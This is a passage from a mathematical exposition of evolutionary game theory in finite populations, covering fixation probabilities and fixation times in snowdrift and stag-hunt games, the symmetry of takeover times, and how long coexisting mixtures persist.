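| 20 | 16.2% | 12.3% | 7.2% | 53.4% |
| 50 | 35.0% | 4.3% | 7.5% | 55.1% |
| 100 | 46.5% | 0.27% | 7.5% | 55.4% |
| Limit | 50% | 0% | 7.5% | 55.7% |

In the Moran process, a lone defector is more likely to take over than a lone cooperator in populations of up to 15, and less likely in larger ones. The defector's chance is 0.76 times the cooperator's at N = 20 and 0.006 times at N = 100. Under pairwise comparison, the defector's chance is 7.4 times the cooperator's at every population size.

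As in the stag hunt, the two processes give different results because the Moran process uses payoff ratios and pairwise comparison uses payoff differences. When cooperators are about to disappear, each of them earns about 2 and each defector about 1. When defectors are about to disappear, each of them earns about 4 and each cooperator about 3. The rare type leads by 1 in both cases, so pairwise comparison protects rare cooperators and rare defectors almost equally, and the defectors' additional partner determines which strategy is favored. In the Moran process, a lead of 2 to 1 protects the last cooperators much better than a lead of 4 to 3 protects the last defectors.

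For pairwise comparison, the limits in the last row are also simple to calculate. A lone mutant of either type survives the early phase with probability 1 − e^(−β), and the population then reaches the plateau. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the lone cooperator a limit of

(1 − e^(−β))/(1 + e^(2β)).

Stronger selection makes the cooperator more likely to survive the early phase but less likely to take over from the mixture. The product of these two probabilities is largest at a selection intensity of about β = 0.5, where it reaches 10.6%.

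Under pairwise comparison, neither strategy's chance of taking over approaches zero as the population grows, because the running game has R + S = T + P, which balances the two sides of the valley apart from the effect of the additional partner. In other snowdrift games, one edge of the valley rises or falls relative to the other in proportion to N. The strategy that is more common in the mixture then takes over in a large population, because fewer individuals of the rarer type have to be lost by chance.

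This rule fails in the Moran process. Raising T from 4 to 4.2 lowers x* to 45%, so cooperators are the minority in the mixture. Under pairwise comparison, a lone cooperator's chance of taking over now shrinks like e^(−0.1βN). In the Moran process with fitness equal to payoff, however, I is still negative, at −0.026, and a lone cooperator's chance still approaches 1/2. So the payoff matrix and the position of x* are not enough to identify which strategy takes over.

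I reaches zero when T is about 4.35. In this balanced case, both edges of the valley contribute to the limit, and both mutants keep a positive chance of taking over. Sample and Allen derived a formula for this limit, which gives a lone cooperator a chance of about 10% and a lone defector about 25%. For slightly larger T, the cooperator's limit is zero.

In the running game, cooperators keep their advantage under weaker selection, but only in larger populations. At w = 0.1, I is only −0.0025, and a lone cooperator has the better chance of taking over only in populations of more than about 70. Under Sample and Allen's rule for small w, the strategies are balanced when R + S = T + P, which would give a lone cooperator a limiting chance of about w/2. That is correct only if the two strategies are mirror images, with R = P and S = T. In the running game, I is negative for every w above zero, so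 the limit is close to w.

Wu, Bauer and colleagues (2014), in *When do microscopic assumptions determine the outcome in evolutionary game dynamics?*, asked when a process based on reproduction and one based on imitation give the same fixation probabilities for every game and every selection intensity. They began with games in which each type's payoff is constant, where the fixation probability depends on a single ratio of downward to upward steps. Equal fixation probabilities therefore require equal ratios. If imitation depends only on the payoff difference, the fitness ratio must too, so fitness must be an exponential function of payoff. If the copying probabilities for opposite payoff differences also add up to 1, the imitation rule must be the Fermi function.

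Linear fitness therefore has no counterpart among rules based on payoff differences. It does have one if imitators respond to both payoffs separately. Suppose that a focal individual copies a role model with probability

f_role model/(f_role model + f_focal).

This imitation rule gives the same fixation probabilities as the Moran process for any fitness function. When fitness equals payoff, a defector earning 1 copies a cooperator earning 2 with probability 2/3, while a cooperator earning 3 copies a defector earning 4 with probability only 4/7. Cooperators therefore also win in large populations of imitators. A Moran process with exponential fitness instead favours defectors in the running example. The winner thus depends on how payoffs determine fitness, not on whether strategies spread by birth or by imitation.

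### When more residents help a lone mutant

In the table above, a lone cooperator's chance of taking over in the Moran process falls from 33.3% at N = 2 to a minimum of 13.5% at N = 11, then rises towards 50%. For a mutant with a constant fitness advantage, this chance never rises with N, because its descendants must replace every additional resident.

Pires and Broom compared 24 payoff orders. In twelve of them, including every coexistence game, a lone mutant's chance of taking over can rise as N grows. They proved that this chance always falls in nine of the others, and they found no exception in systematic tests of the remaining three.

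| Mutant's situation | Payoff orders | Orders that allow a rise |
|---|---|---|
| Coexistence game | 6 | 6 |
| Mutant's strategy dominates | 6 | 5 |
| Residents' strategy dominates | 6 | 0 |
| Coordination game | 6 | 1 (stag hunters) |

A strategy dominates if it earns more than the other against either type of opponent, as defection does in the prisoner's dilemma. When the mutant plays A, the exception among the dominating strategies has payoffs ordered a > b > d > c.

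The curves differ between the six orders for coexistence games. Pires and Broom found the following shapes.

| Order of payoffs | If the limit is positive | If the limit is zero |
|---|---|---|
| c > a > b > d (snowdrift cooperator) | Falls, then rises | Falls throughout, or falls, rises and falls |
| b > d > c > a (snowdrift defector) | Falls throughout, or falls, then rises | Falls throughout, or falls, rises and falls |
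| b > c > a > d | Falls, then rises, or rises throughout | Not found |
| b > c > d > a | Falls, then rises, or rises throughout | Falls throughout, or falls, rises and falls |
| c > b > a > d | Falls, then rises | Falls throughout, or falls, rises and falls |
| c > b > d > a | Not found | Falls throughout, or falls, rises and falls |

In the snowdrift game, whenever a lone cooperator's chance of taking over approached a positive limit as the population grew, it first fell and then rose. The curves with two turning points appear when I is slightly above zero. In one of Pires and Broom's examples, the running game with P raised from 1 to 1.235, the chance falls and then recovers over intermediate population sizes, as it would if I were negative. It approaches zero only in much larger populations.

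An additional resident adds a term to the sum q_0 + … + q_(N−1), which lowers the mutant's chance of taking over, but it also changes the ratios from which all the terms are built. In a population of three with one cooperator, half of each defector's possible partners are cooperators, so each defector earns 2.5 and the cooperator earns 2. In a population of 20 with one cooperator, only one in 19 of a defector's possible partners is a cooperator, so each defector earns 1.16 and the cooperator earns 1.7 times as much. The cooperator's descendants also meet mostly defectors for longer in the larger population, and cooperators have their largest relative advantage against defectors.

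In the running game, the second effect outweighs the first once N exceeds 11. The sum then falls from 7.4 at N = 11 to 2.2 at N = 100, although it has nine times as many terms. A lone snowdrift cooperator can never gain from an increase in population size from two to three, however. Pires and Broom showed that, with fitness equal to payoff, this requires T > P and

R + S > 2T(T + P)/(T − P).

The right-hand side is always greater than 2T, while R and S are both smaller than T in the snowdrift game.

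Weaker selection moves the minimum to larger populations. In a hawk-dove game with R = 5.5, S = 5, T = 6 and P = 3, Pires and Broom found that the population size at which a lone dove's chance starts to rise is roughly proportional to 1/w, so halving the selection intensity w about doubles that size. They also confirmed that pairwise comparison can produce all the shapes they found. In the running game at β = 1, the lone cooperator's chance is lowest at N = 12, at 7.1%, and later rises only to 7.5%.

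Stag hunters can benefit from a larger population for the opposite reason, which is that they do better with other stag hunters as partners. In a population of two, a lone stag hunter has to replace its only partner without meeting another stag hunter. In a population of three, there can be two stag hunters before they take over, and half of each one's partners are then stag hunters. In a population of six, this share can reach 80%. The payoff R for a joint hunt therefore matters in populations larger than two, and if it is large enough, it outweighs the disadvantage of having an additional hare hunter to replace.

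With S = 1, T = 3 and P = 2, the inequality requires R to exceed 29 before a lone stag hunter's chance of taking over rises between N = 2 and N = 3. The increase cannot last, because selection works against stag hunters until they reach a threshold number, which grows with the population. Pires and Broom showed how the pattern changes with T when R = 50, S = 1 and P = 2. At T = 18 the stag hunter's chance first rises and then falls, at T = 25 it falls, rises and falls again, and at T = 45 it only falls. They also proved that a lone hare hunter's chance always falls as N grows in any stag hunt with four different positive payoffs.

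## How long a takeover lasts

In a stag hunt with a population of 40, under pairwise comparison with β = 1, a lone stag hunter takes over about once in 530,000 attempts, and a successful takeover takes 937 steps on average. A neutral mutant takes over far more often, once in 40 attempts, but more slowly, in 3,120 steps on average. In the snowdrift game, takeovers in a large population are slow because they pass through a mixture of the two strategies whose lifetime grows exponentially with the population size N.

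### Two averages

*Fixation times on directed graphs* uses the term absorption time for the average time until a population becomes uniform. Unlike the conditional fixation time, this average includes runs in which the mutant's line dies out.

A population becomes uniform much sooner on average than a takeover finishes, because most mutant lines die out early. In the Moran process without selection, a population with one mutant becomes uniform after an average of N(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1)) steps, while a takeover lasts an average of N(N − 1) steps. With 100 individuals, these averages are 518 and 9,900 steps, or about 5 and 99 generations if N steps count as one generation.

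Antal and Scheuring derived an exact formula for the conditional fixation time of a lone mutant. In the notation of the earlier sections, it is the sum over all mixed states n = 1, …, N − 1 of

φ_n(1 − φ_n)/(φ_1 q_n p⁺(n)).

Each term is the conditional sojourn time with n mutants. It is large where either type could still take over, where the landscape is low and where the number of mutants seldom changes. Without selection, φ_n = n/N, q_n = 1 and p⁺(n) = n(N − n)/N², so every term equals N and the terms sum to the known total of N(N − 1). Under pairwise comparison, the neutral total is 2N(N − 1).

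### The same run backwards

In the running stag hunt at β = 1, a lone hare hunter is 7.4 times as likely to take over as a lone stag hunter, but successful takeovers by either type last 341 steps on average in a population of 20. Antal and Scheuring proved that the two averages are equal in every two-strategy game, at any selection intensity, provided that the number of mutants changes by at most one per step. In *A symmetry of fixation times in evolutionary dynamics*, Taylor, Iwasa and Nowak (2006) independently proved that the whole distribution of takeover times is the same for both strategies.

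Antal and Scheuring's second proof reverses each takeover. Suppose the number of stag hunters in a population of four goes through 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 4. Visiting the same mixed states in the opposite order gives 3, 2, 1, 2, 1, and one more step down leads to 0. This reversed run is a takeover by a lone hare hunter, and it has the same number of steps. Each takeover by a stag hunter pairs with exactly one takeover by a hare hunter in this way.

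The two runs usually have different probabilities. A run from 1 to N goes up between each pair of neighbouring mixed states once more than it goes down, and then takes the final step to N. Its probability is therefore

C × p⁺(1)p⁺(2)…p⁺(N − 1),

where C is the product for the remaining steps, which are matched pairs of upward and downward steps and steps without change. The reversed run has the same C, but with a downward step left over in each place:

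C × p⁻(1)p⁻(2)…p⁻(N − 1).

Every reversed run is q_(N−1) times as probable as the original. In the running stag-hunt example, with four individuals and fitness equal to payoff, this factor is 28/9. Takeovers by hare hunters are therefore more frequent than takeovers by stag hunters, but the proportions of short and long takeovers are the same for both.

The two runs spend the same amount of time in each mixed state, so their conditional sojourn times also agree. Altrock and colleagues had found this agreement numerically.

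Taylor and colleagues identified two conditions under which the symmetry holds in more general processes. First, a strategy can disappear only from a state in which exactly one individual plays it. Second, the moves between mixed states must satisfy detailed balance, which means that each state can be given a positive weight so that the weight of i times the probability of moving from i to j equals the weight of j times the probability of moving back. A process that moves one step at a time always satisfies detailed balance. The symmetry therefore also holds for individuals arranged in a ring who interact and compete only with their neighbours.

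The Wright–Fisher process violates both conditions, because it replaces everyone at once and can jump from any mixed state to a uniform one. Taylor and colleagues found that the two conditional times differ under this process, and that the difference grows as selection becomes stronger.

The symmetry also fails for groups of mutants. In the running stag hunt with fitness equal to payoff, if the population starts with two stag hunters and two hare hunters, takeovers by the stag hunters last 7.7 steps on average and takeovers by the hare hunters last 8.3. The times differ because a takeover by two stag hunters, when reversed, starts with one hare hunter rather than two.

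### Why the rare takeovers are quick

The table gives conditional fixation times for the running stag hunt under pairwise comparison with β = 1. They apply to lone mutants of either type.

| N | Lone stag hunter's chance | Steps to take over | Generations | Neutral mutant's steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 149 | 109 | 10.9 | 180 |
| 20 | 1 in 2,554 | 341 | 17.1 | 760 |
| 40 | 1 in 530,000 | 937 | 23.4 | 3,120 |

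When a few stag hunters live among many hare hunters, their number falls on average. The longer it stays below the threshold, the more likely they are to die out, so most lines that take over are those that happened to grow quickly. Ashcroft, Altrock and Galla (2014) give the same explanation in *Fixation in finite populations evolving in fluctuating environments*.

A successful rise from one stag hunter to the threshold takes as long as a fall from the threshold to one stag hunter, because each is the other in reverse. Selection drives the falls, so both are fast. In a population of 20, a takeover spends 28 steps with one stag hunter, 14 with six and 30 with nineteen. A neutral takeover under pairwise comparison spends 40 steps in each mixed state.

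As selection becomes stronger, successful runs contain fewer downward steps. As β approaches infinity, the downward steps disappear, the average length of these runs approaches 2N(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1)), or 142 steps for N = 20, and their probability approaches zero. In this limit, every step that isn't upward leaves the population unchanged, either because the two individuals play the same strategy or because the focal individual keeps its own.

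Altrock and Traulsen studied the same limit in *Deterministic evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations* (2009), using a process in which payoffs affect both who reproduces and who dies. In this limit, a population playing a coordination game that starts with i mutants, above the threshold, consists entirely of mutants after exactly N − i steps. In a coexistence game, the population never becomes uniform because it cannot leave the neighbourhood of the equilibrium.

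Antal and Scheuring found that the conditional fixation time in a coordination game grows like N ln N for large population size N. Most of the argument concerns states in which one strategy is rare. When there are n stag hunters and n is much smaller than N, the probability that a step involves one individual of each type is about n/N, so the population spends a number of steps proportional to N/n in that state. The sum N/1 + N/2 + N/3 + ... grows like N ln N. The same delay occurs when only a few hare hunters remain.

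Antal and Scheuring roughly estimated that the region around the threshold adds only a constant multiple of N to the takeover time. This is too low, because selection is weak near the threshold and the population takes a number of generations proportional to ln N to cross the region. In the running example at β = 1, this region contributes about 4N ln N and the two ends together about 4.3N ln N, so the total is still of order N ln N. In the table, each doubling of the population adds a little over six generations to the takeover time but doubles the neutral time.

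### What weak selection changes

Altrock and Traulsen calculated both averages for weak selection in *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection*. They wrote the payoff difference with i mutants as

π_A − π_B = ui + v, where u = (R + P − S − T)/(N − 1).

In a large population, the constant v is approximately S − P, the advantage of a lone cooperator. The coefficient u measures how this advantage changes with each additional cooperator. It is positive in every stag hunt and negative in every snowdrift game.

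To first order in the selection intensity, the average over all runs depends only on v and the conditional fixation time only on u:

pairwise comparison: 2N(N − 1) − βuN(N − 1)(N² + N − 6)/18,

Moran process: N(N − 1) − wuN²(N − 1)(N − 2)/36.

The symmetry between lone mutants means that v has no first-order effect on how long a takeover lasts. If u is zero, one strategy always earns v more than the other, and a mutant with this advantage takes over in the same time as a mutant with the equivalent disadvantage. A first-order effect would lengthen one takeover and shorten the other. The average over all runs does depend on v, because most lines die out while mutants are rare, and v affects how soon this happens.

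For N = 20 and β = 0.05, the formulas give the following averages for a lone cooperator under pairwise comparison.

| Runs counted | No selection | Stag hunt | Snowdrift |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 142 | 124 | 157 |
| Takeovers | 760 | 714 | 806 |

Stag hunters die out or take over sooner than neutral mutants, while snowdrift cooperators take longer to do either. In the prisoner's dilemma with R = 3, S = 1, T = 4 and P = 2, u is zero, so to first order a takeover lasts as long as it would without selection. Altrock and Traulsen's numerical examples suggest that the approximation is good only when β is at most about 1/N.

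### Three conjectures

Antal and Scheuring evaluated their exact formula for about 50,000 random payoff matrices at each population size from 2 to 100, using the Moran process with fitness equal to payoff. They found no exception to three rules, which they stated as conjectures:

1. In a coordination game, a takeover lasts at most N(N − 1) steps.
2. If both lone mutants are more likely to take over than a neutral mutant, a takeover lasts at least N(N − 1) steps.
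3. If selection opposes the invasion of both lone mutants, a takeover lasts at most N(N − 1) steps.

All three follow from the weak-selection formula to first order. Coordination games have a positive u. So does any game in which each strategy earns less than the other when only one player uses it, because the payoff difference must rise from negative to positive. Selection can favour both takeovers only if the landscape has a valley, which requires a negative u.

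Under pairwise comparison, the first and third conjectures hold at every selection intensity, with 2N(N − 1) as the neutral value. The proof compares the sojourn time in a state n with its value in a simpler process. Let e^(2x) be the ratio of downward to upward steps at n. Because u is positive, this ratio is higher in the states below n and lower in those above. If it were e^(2x) everywhere, the sums of the q_k on both sides of n would be larger relative to q_n, and so would the sojourn time. In that simpler process, the sojourn time is

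2N × [N/(n(N − n))] × coth x/[coth(nx) + coth((N − n)x)].

For positive x, tanh(nx) is at most n tanh x, so coth(nx) is at least (coth x)/n. Likewise, coth((N − n)x) is at least (coth x)/(N − n). The denominator is therefore at least coth x × N/(n(N − n)), and the sojourn time is at most 2N. If x is negative, the signs cancel and the same bound holds. If x is zero, the sojourn time is exactly 2N. Selection therefore never lengthens the time spent in any mixed state.

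This proof does not carry over to the Moran process. In the stag hunt example with four individuals, a takeover spends an average of 4.09 steps with one stag hunter, slightly more than the 4 steps under neutral drift, although the takeover is shorter overall. For the Moran process, the first and third conjectures rest on the numerical search, the weak-selection formula and the N ln N growth in large populations. The second has similar support, but with exponential growth instead of N ln N growth. *Absorption and fixation times for evolutionary processes on graphs* examines how fixation time changes with a mutant's fitness, but only when that fitness does not depend on the population's composition, so it does not cover games.

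The condition in the second conjecture matters because a takeover in a coexistence game can be faster than a neutral one. Antal and Scheuring's example has S = 4, T = 3 and P = 1, with R below 3. The exact formula gives these values for a population of 20.

| R | Number of A players at equilibrium | Steps to take over | Neutral value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 2,122 | 380 |
| 2.9 | 18.7 | 243 | 380 |

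With R = 1, selection strongly pulls the population back to a mixed state, so either strategy must take over against selection. With R = 2.9, selection drives the population to a state with only one or two B players, and chance soon removes them. Each strategy can still invade the other. For example, a lone B player earns a total of 57 from its 19 partners, while each A player earns 56.2. But a lone B player takes over only about once in 66,000 attempts, so selection does not favour takeover by B. As the population grows, so does the number of B players at equilibrium, and the time to takeover eventually grows exponentially with population size.

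### When a favoured mutant is slower than a neutral one

A strategy that earns more than its opponent in every mixed state can still take over more slowly than a neutral one, an effect Altrock and colleagues call stochastic slowdown. They studied a lone defector in a population of 20, using a Moran process with exponential fitness and a prisoner's dilemma with R = 1, S = −0.1, T = 5 and P = 0.

Without selection, the defector's takeover lasts 380 steps. Any positive β below about 0.07 lengthens it, by up to about 4%. Stronger selection shortens it, to 71 steps in the limit of infinite β.

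A defector earns 4 more than a cooperator when almost everyone cooperates, but only 0.1 more when almost everyone defects. Under weak selection, takeovers therefore spend less time than neutral ones in states with few defectors and more time in states with many. When β is small, the added time exceeds the time saved, so takeovers last longer than neutral ones. As β increases, the time saved comes to exceed the time added.

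Altrock and colleagues explained the extra time with a simpler model. It has four individuals and no game, and the number of mutants changes at every step. With two or three mutants, an increase and a decrease are equally likely. With one mutant, an increase has probability (1 + β)/2. Raising β from 0 to 1 raises the mutant's chance of taking over from 1/4 to 1 but also lengthens the average takeover from 5 steps to 9.

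In this model, a larger β raises the average takeover time without slowing any individual step. When β is small, a line that falls back to one mutant is likely to die out. When β is large, it returns to two mutants, and its numbers may fluctuate for a long time before it takes over. Selection keeps these slow runs from ending in extinction, so they count toward the average. In a stag hunt, selection against rare stag hunters eliminates the slow runs, which lowers the average.

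According to the weak-selection formula, favoured mutants slow down only if their advantage shrinks as they spread, which makes u negative. Under pairwise comparison this condition is necessary at any selection intensity, since the proof in the previous section covers every game in which u is zero or positive. Altrock and colleagues also found no slowdown in coordination games when they analysed the Moran process numerically. They note that the range of β with slowdown shrinks like 1/N, so the effect is limited to small populations or very weak selection.

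In snowdrift games, the takeover time can change direction twice as β increases. Altrock and colleagues considered a lone defector in a population of 30 with R = 1, S = 0.1, T = 1.2 and P = 0, where the equilibrium is at about two thirds defectors. As β increases from zero, the takeover first becomes slower than the neutral 870 steps, then faster, and then slower again without limit.

At low β, the population spends longer in most states than it would without selection. At β = 5, it passes through the early states so quickly that the total time falls below the neutral value. At β of about 20, it still spends less time in the early states than it would without selection, but it spends much longer in the states with more than about 20 defectors, where selection pushes it back towards the mixture.

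### Payoffs that switch between the two games

Ashcroft and colleagues let the environment alternate at random between a coexistence game and a coordination game. In both games, players of the same strategy earn R = P = 1. The coexistence game has S = 1.5 and T = 1.9, and the coordination game has S = 0.5 and T = 0.1. The payoff differences are exact opposites, as in the running examples, and both games have their equilibrium at about 36% mutants. The population of 50 followed a Moran process with exponential fitness and β = 0.5.

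In each step, the environment switches from the coexistence game to the coordination game with probability p₊ and back with probability p₋. Ashcroft and colleagues fixed p₋ at 0.01 and varied p₊, so a larger p₊ meant more time in the coordination game.

Ashcroft and colleagues found that takeovers became faster as the population spent more time in the coordination game. In the coexistence game, the number of mutants can rise and fall for a long time before they take over, whereas the coordination game soon leaves the population all mutant or all resident.

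The mutant's chance of taking over was highest when p₊ and p₋ were about equal, so it did not follow the same trend. The fixation formula gives a lone mutant a 0.22% chance if the coexistence game is permanent and 0.56% if the coordination game is. When switching is fast and equal in both directions, the opposing payoff differences nearly cancel, so the chance approaches the neutral value of 2%.

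Slower switching helps for a related reason. The coexistence game favors mutants while they are rare, and the coordination game favors them once they are common. The best switching rate depends on where the equilibrium lies. More time in the coexistence game is better if the equilibrium is close to the all-mutant state, and more time in the coordination game is better if it is close to the all-resident state.

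The game in which the mutant first appeared strongly affected its chance of success when switching was slow, but hardly affected how long successful takeovers lasted. A mutant that starts in the coordination game usually disappears unless the environment changes soon. Most successful runs from that start therefore have an early change, after which they resemble runs that began in the coexistence game.

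In two-player games, switching between environments made takeovers faster than in a permanent coexistence game, but not faster than in both permanent environments. In *How successful are mutants in multiplayer games with fluctuating environments*, Baron and Galla (2018) studied three-player games with two interior equilibria, at 30% and 70% mutants, where each change of environment reversed the direction of selection. They found that in a population of 50, some switching patterns produced faster takeovers than either environment did on its own.

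### Payoffs that lag behind

In Mohamadichamgavi and Broom's model, fitness depends on the number of mutants τ steps earlier. Increasing τ from zero first lengthens stag-hunt takeovers and then shortens them, and it has the opposite effect in the snowdrift game. Both results come from a Moran process in which fitness equals payoff and the offspring never replaces its parent. Under this replacement rule, a neutral takeover lasts (N − 1)² steps, or 16 in a population of five.

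In their stag hunt, a lone stag hunter gets one sixth of a hare hunter's payoff. In a population of five, takeovers last longest when the delay is 12 steps. Successful runs then spend much longer with two stag hunters than they do without a delay, when that stage is the shortest. This is probably because stag hunters who have become common still reproduce at the low rate they had when they were rare, so the takeover no longer speeds up towards the end.

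In one snowdrift game, a cooperator earns 2 against a defector, while a defector earns 6 against a cooperator and nothing against another defector. Without delay, the longest stage of a takeover is the one with two cooperators. The time spent in that stage falls as the delay grows to 10 steps, then rises again. Takeovers are fastest and the average sojourn time is lowest at a delay of 10 steps.

When delays are so long that fitness no longer changes during a run, the exact formula applies again. For N = 5, it gives the following conditional sojourn times.

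| Very long delay | 1 mutant | 2 mutants | 3 mutants | 4 mutants | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunter | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 10.3 |
| Snowdrift cooperator | 3.6 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 15.6 |
| Neutral mutant | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |

The profiles have the shapes that Mohamadichamgavi and Broom found at τ = 100, with times that fall as stag hunters spread and rise as snowdrift cooperators spread. In both games the total time is lower than without delay. The stag hunter now has one sixth of the hare hunters' fitness at every stage, so it takes over only once in 1,555 attempts. By the symmetry of lone mutants, its takeovers are exactly as quick as those of a mutant six times as fit as the residents. The snowdrift cooperator has a constant advantage of one third, so its takeover is only slightly quicker than a neutral mutant's.

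## How long a snowdrift mixture persists

When a single cooperator appears in a snowdrift population of 100 under pairwise comparison with β = 1, cooperation either dies out early or, with probability 62%, spreads to about half of the population. This spread takes roughly 15 generations. The share of cooperators then fluctuates around one half for an average of 43 billion generations, until a run of chance events eliminates one of the two strategies.

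That final run, from the mixture down to a single cooperator, takes only about 15 generations, because it is the reverse of a rise from one cooperator to the mixture, which takes the same time. Nearly all of the mixture's lifetime passes before the run begins.

### The spread of a surviving mixture

Without mutation, one strategy eventually takes over the whole population, so the mixture is described by a quasi-stationary distribution instead of a stationary one. If a population starts with this distribution over its mixed states, it still has the same distribution at any later time, given that both strategies have survived. Denisov, Vershinina and colleagues (2020), in *Quasi-stationary states of game-driven systems*, trace the concept to Yaglom, who asked in 1947 how a process that must eventually end is distributed after a long time if it has not ended yet. The quasi-stationary distribution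 answers that question.

*Quasi-stationary distributions for randomly perturbed dynamical systems* (2011) shows that a finite chain has exactly one quasi-stationary distribution if every mixed state can be reached from every other and the chain is aperiodic on those states. Both processes used here meet this condition. In the snowdrift population of four with fitness equal to payoff, the distribution is 38.6% for one cooperator, 35.6% for two and 25.8% for three. Starting from this distribution, both strategies survive each step with probability 88.5%, so the mixture lasts 8.7 steps on average.

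This survival probability is the same at every step, so a mixture that has already lasted a million generations has the same expected remaining lifetime as one that has just formed. *Quasi-stationary distributions and sharp metastable asymptotics for birth–death processes* (Hou, Yan and Zhou, 2026) states the continuous-time version, in which the survival time is exactly exponential.

In a large population, the width of the distribution follows from a balance between selection and chance. Let δ = x − 1/2 be the deviation from equilibrium in the running game. The payoff difference is −2δ, so under pairwise comparison selection changes δ by about −βδ/(4N) per step. The number of cooperators changes by one in about a quarter of all steps, which adds 1/(4N²) to the variance of δ each time step. The variance v stops changing when selection removes as much as chance adds:

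βv/(2N) = 1/(4N²), so v = 1/(2βN).

With N = 100 and β = 1, the share of cooperators has a standard deviation of 0.07 and is between 36% and 64% about 95% of the time. Selection shrinks a deviation from 50% by a factor of e in 4/β generations. For other snowdrift payoffs, the variance of the share is 1/[βN(S − P + T − R)].

The formula fails when selection is so strong that the predicted width is less than one individual. Altrock and colleagues showed that, as β grows without limit, the time in a coexistence game becomes concentrated in two neighbouring states, one on either side of the equilibrium. In the running game with 20 individuals, one state lies exactly on the equilibrium, so the time becomes concentrated in three states, with eight, nine and ten cooperators.

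### From width to lifetime

The edges lie half the range away from the equilibrium. If the distribution is a bell curve with variance 1/(2βN), its height at an edge relative to the centre is

exp(−(1/2)²/(2v)) = exp(−βN/4).

The valley in the landscape of the q_k is about βN/4 deep, which gives the same number. A strategy can disappear only after the population reaches an edge of the landscape, so the mixture's lifetime contains the factor exp(βN/4), which is 7 × 10¹⁰ for N = 100 and β = 1.

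The exact lifetime is longer because the population takes time to move between states and often moves back from an edge without losing a strategy. The table gives the exact average time for a population that starts with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors to become uniform.

| N (β = 1) | exp(N/4) | Lifetime in steps | Lifetime in generations | Steps without selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
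| 20 | 148 | 5,200 | 260 | 535 |
| 50 | 270,000 | 12 million | 240,000 | 3,400 |
| 100 | 72 billion | 4.3 trillion | 43 billion | 13,800 |

The starting number of cooperators has little effect on how long the mixture lasts unless it is close to zero or the full population size. Selection strength matters as much as population size, since only their product enters the exponent. With 20 individuals and β = 0.05, the valley has a depth of about 0.25, which barely delays fixation.

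When x* is not at one half, the two edges are at different heights above the valley floor:

losing the cooperators: βN(S − P)²/[2(S − P + T − R)],

losing the defectors: βN(T − R)²/[2(S − P + T − R)].

The lower of the two climbs determines how long the mixture lasts. Raising T from 4 to 4.2 in the running game increases the defectors' advantage among cooperators and moves the mixture to 45% cooperators. The lower climb falls from 0.25βN to 0.227βN, so with N = 100 and β = 1 the mixture lasts about a tenth as long. Strengthening the incentive to be the rare type for only one of the two strategies can therefore shorten coexistence.

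In the Moran process with fitness equal to payoff, the climb in the running example is 0.141N to the loss of cooperators and 0.080N to the loss of defectors. A mixture of 100 individuals lasts just under two million steps instead of 4.3 trillion.

### The same barrier in the stag hunt

The depth of the snowdrift valley equals the height of the stag hunt's hill, so the exponent in the snowdrift mixture's lifetime also appears, with a minus sign, in a lone mutant's chance of taking over in the stag hunt. With N = 100 and β = 1, a lone stag hunter takes over about once in 2.7 trillion attempts, while a snowdrift mixture lasts 4.3 trillion steps. Both numbers contain the exponential factor e²⁵.

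The next table divides the average takeover by a lone cooperator into the steps spent with each number of cooperators.

| Cooperators (N = 20, β = 1) | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 19 | Whole takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 28 | 14 | 15 | 17 | 30 | 341 |
| No selection | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 760 |
| Snowdrift | 65 | 327 | 564 | 139 | 38 | 5,336 |

Snowdrift populations spend the most time at intermediate mixtures, where stag-hunt populations spend the least. An evenly mixed snowdrift population of 20 takes 5,200 steps on average to become uniform, compared with 197 in the stag hunt.

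During snowdrift takeovers, populations also spend extra time with a single cooperator, although selection favours cooperators there. Many of these steps occur after a population has reached the mixture and fallen back to one cooperator. With 19 cooperators, the time is slightly below the neutral value because selection soon increases the number of defectors again.

### The WKB method

When there are two strategies and the population changes by one individual at a time, exact sums give both the lifetime and the distribution. These sums do not extend to processes that change several individuals at once or to games with more strategies. Mobilia and Assaf (2009), in *Fixation in Evolutionary Games under Non-Vanishing Selection*, and Assaf and Mobilia (2010), in *Large Fluctuations and Fixation in Evolutionary Games*, therefore adapted the WKB (Wentzel-Kramers-Brillouin) method, which approximates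 a quantity that varies exponentially by solving for its exponent.

Their calculation for coexistence games has five steps.

1. After the population reaches the mixture, write the probability of n cooperators at time t as u_n e^(−t/τ), where u_n is the quasi-stationary distribution and τ is the lifetime.
2. Because τ is enormous, ignore the loss per step, so that as much probability enters each state as leaves it.
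3. Write u_n as exp(−Nψ(x) − ψ₁(x)), with x = n/N, and expand in powers of 1/N. The largest terms give

   p⁺(e^(ψ′) − 1) + p⁻(e^(−ψ′) − 1) = 0,

   where ψ′ is the slope of ψ. The useful solution is ψ′ = log(p⁻/p⁺). The next terms give ψ₁ = ½ log(p⁺p⁻).
4. This form fails near the edges, where the step probabilities approach zero. There, treat them as proportional to the number of the rare type, solve the simpler equations exactly and match the two solutions where both are valid.
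5. Add the rates at which probability flows into the two uniform states. The lifetime is the reciprocal of this total.

The curve ψ is the landscape that the products q_k already provide, so step 3 does not change the exponent that Antal and Scheuring had found. The method adds the factor in front of the exponential and the shape of the whole distribution. For the running game under pairwise comparison, Assaf and Mobilia's formulas give

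τ ≈ [2√(πN/β)/sinh(β/2)] × e^(βN/4).

This comes to 4,500 steps for N = 20, 13 million for N = 50 and 4.9 trillion for N = 100. The last value is 14% too high because the calculation lets individuals play against themselves.

The equation in step 3 also describes how a mixture ends. Physicists treat it as the energy equation of a moving particle, and its solution gives the most probable path to the edge. With a single variable, this path retraces the replicator-like path into the mixture at the same speed. This confirms that the final run is as short as the initial growth.

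Assaf and Mobilia also report a separate fixation time for each strategy, with different exponents. Each is the time that strategy would take to fix if the other could not. Runs that start in the mixture last τ on average, whichever strategy fixes, consistent with the symmetry of takeover times.

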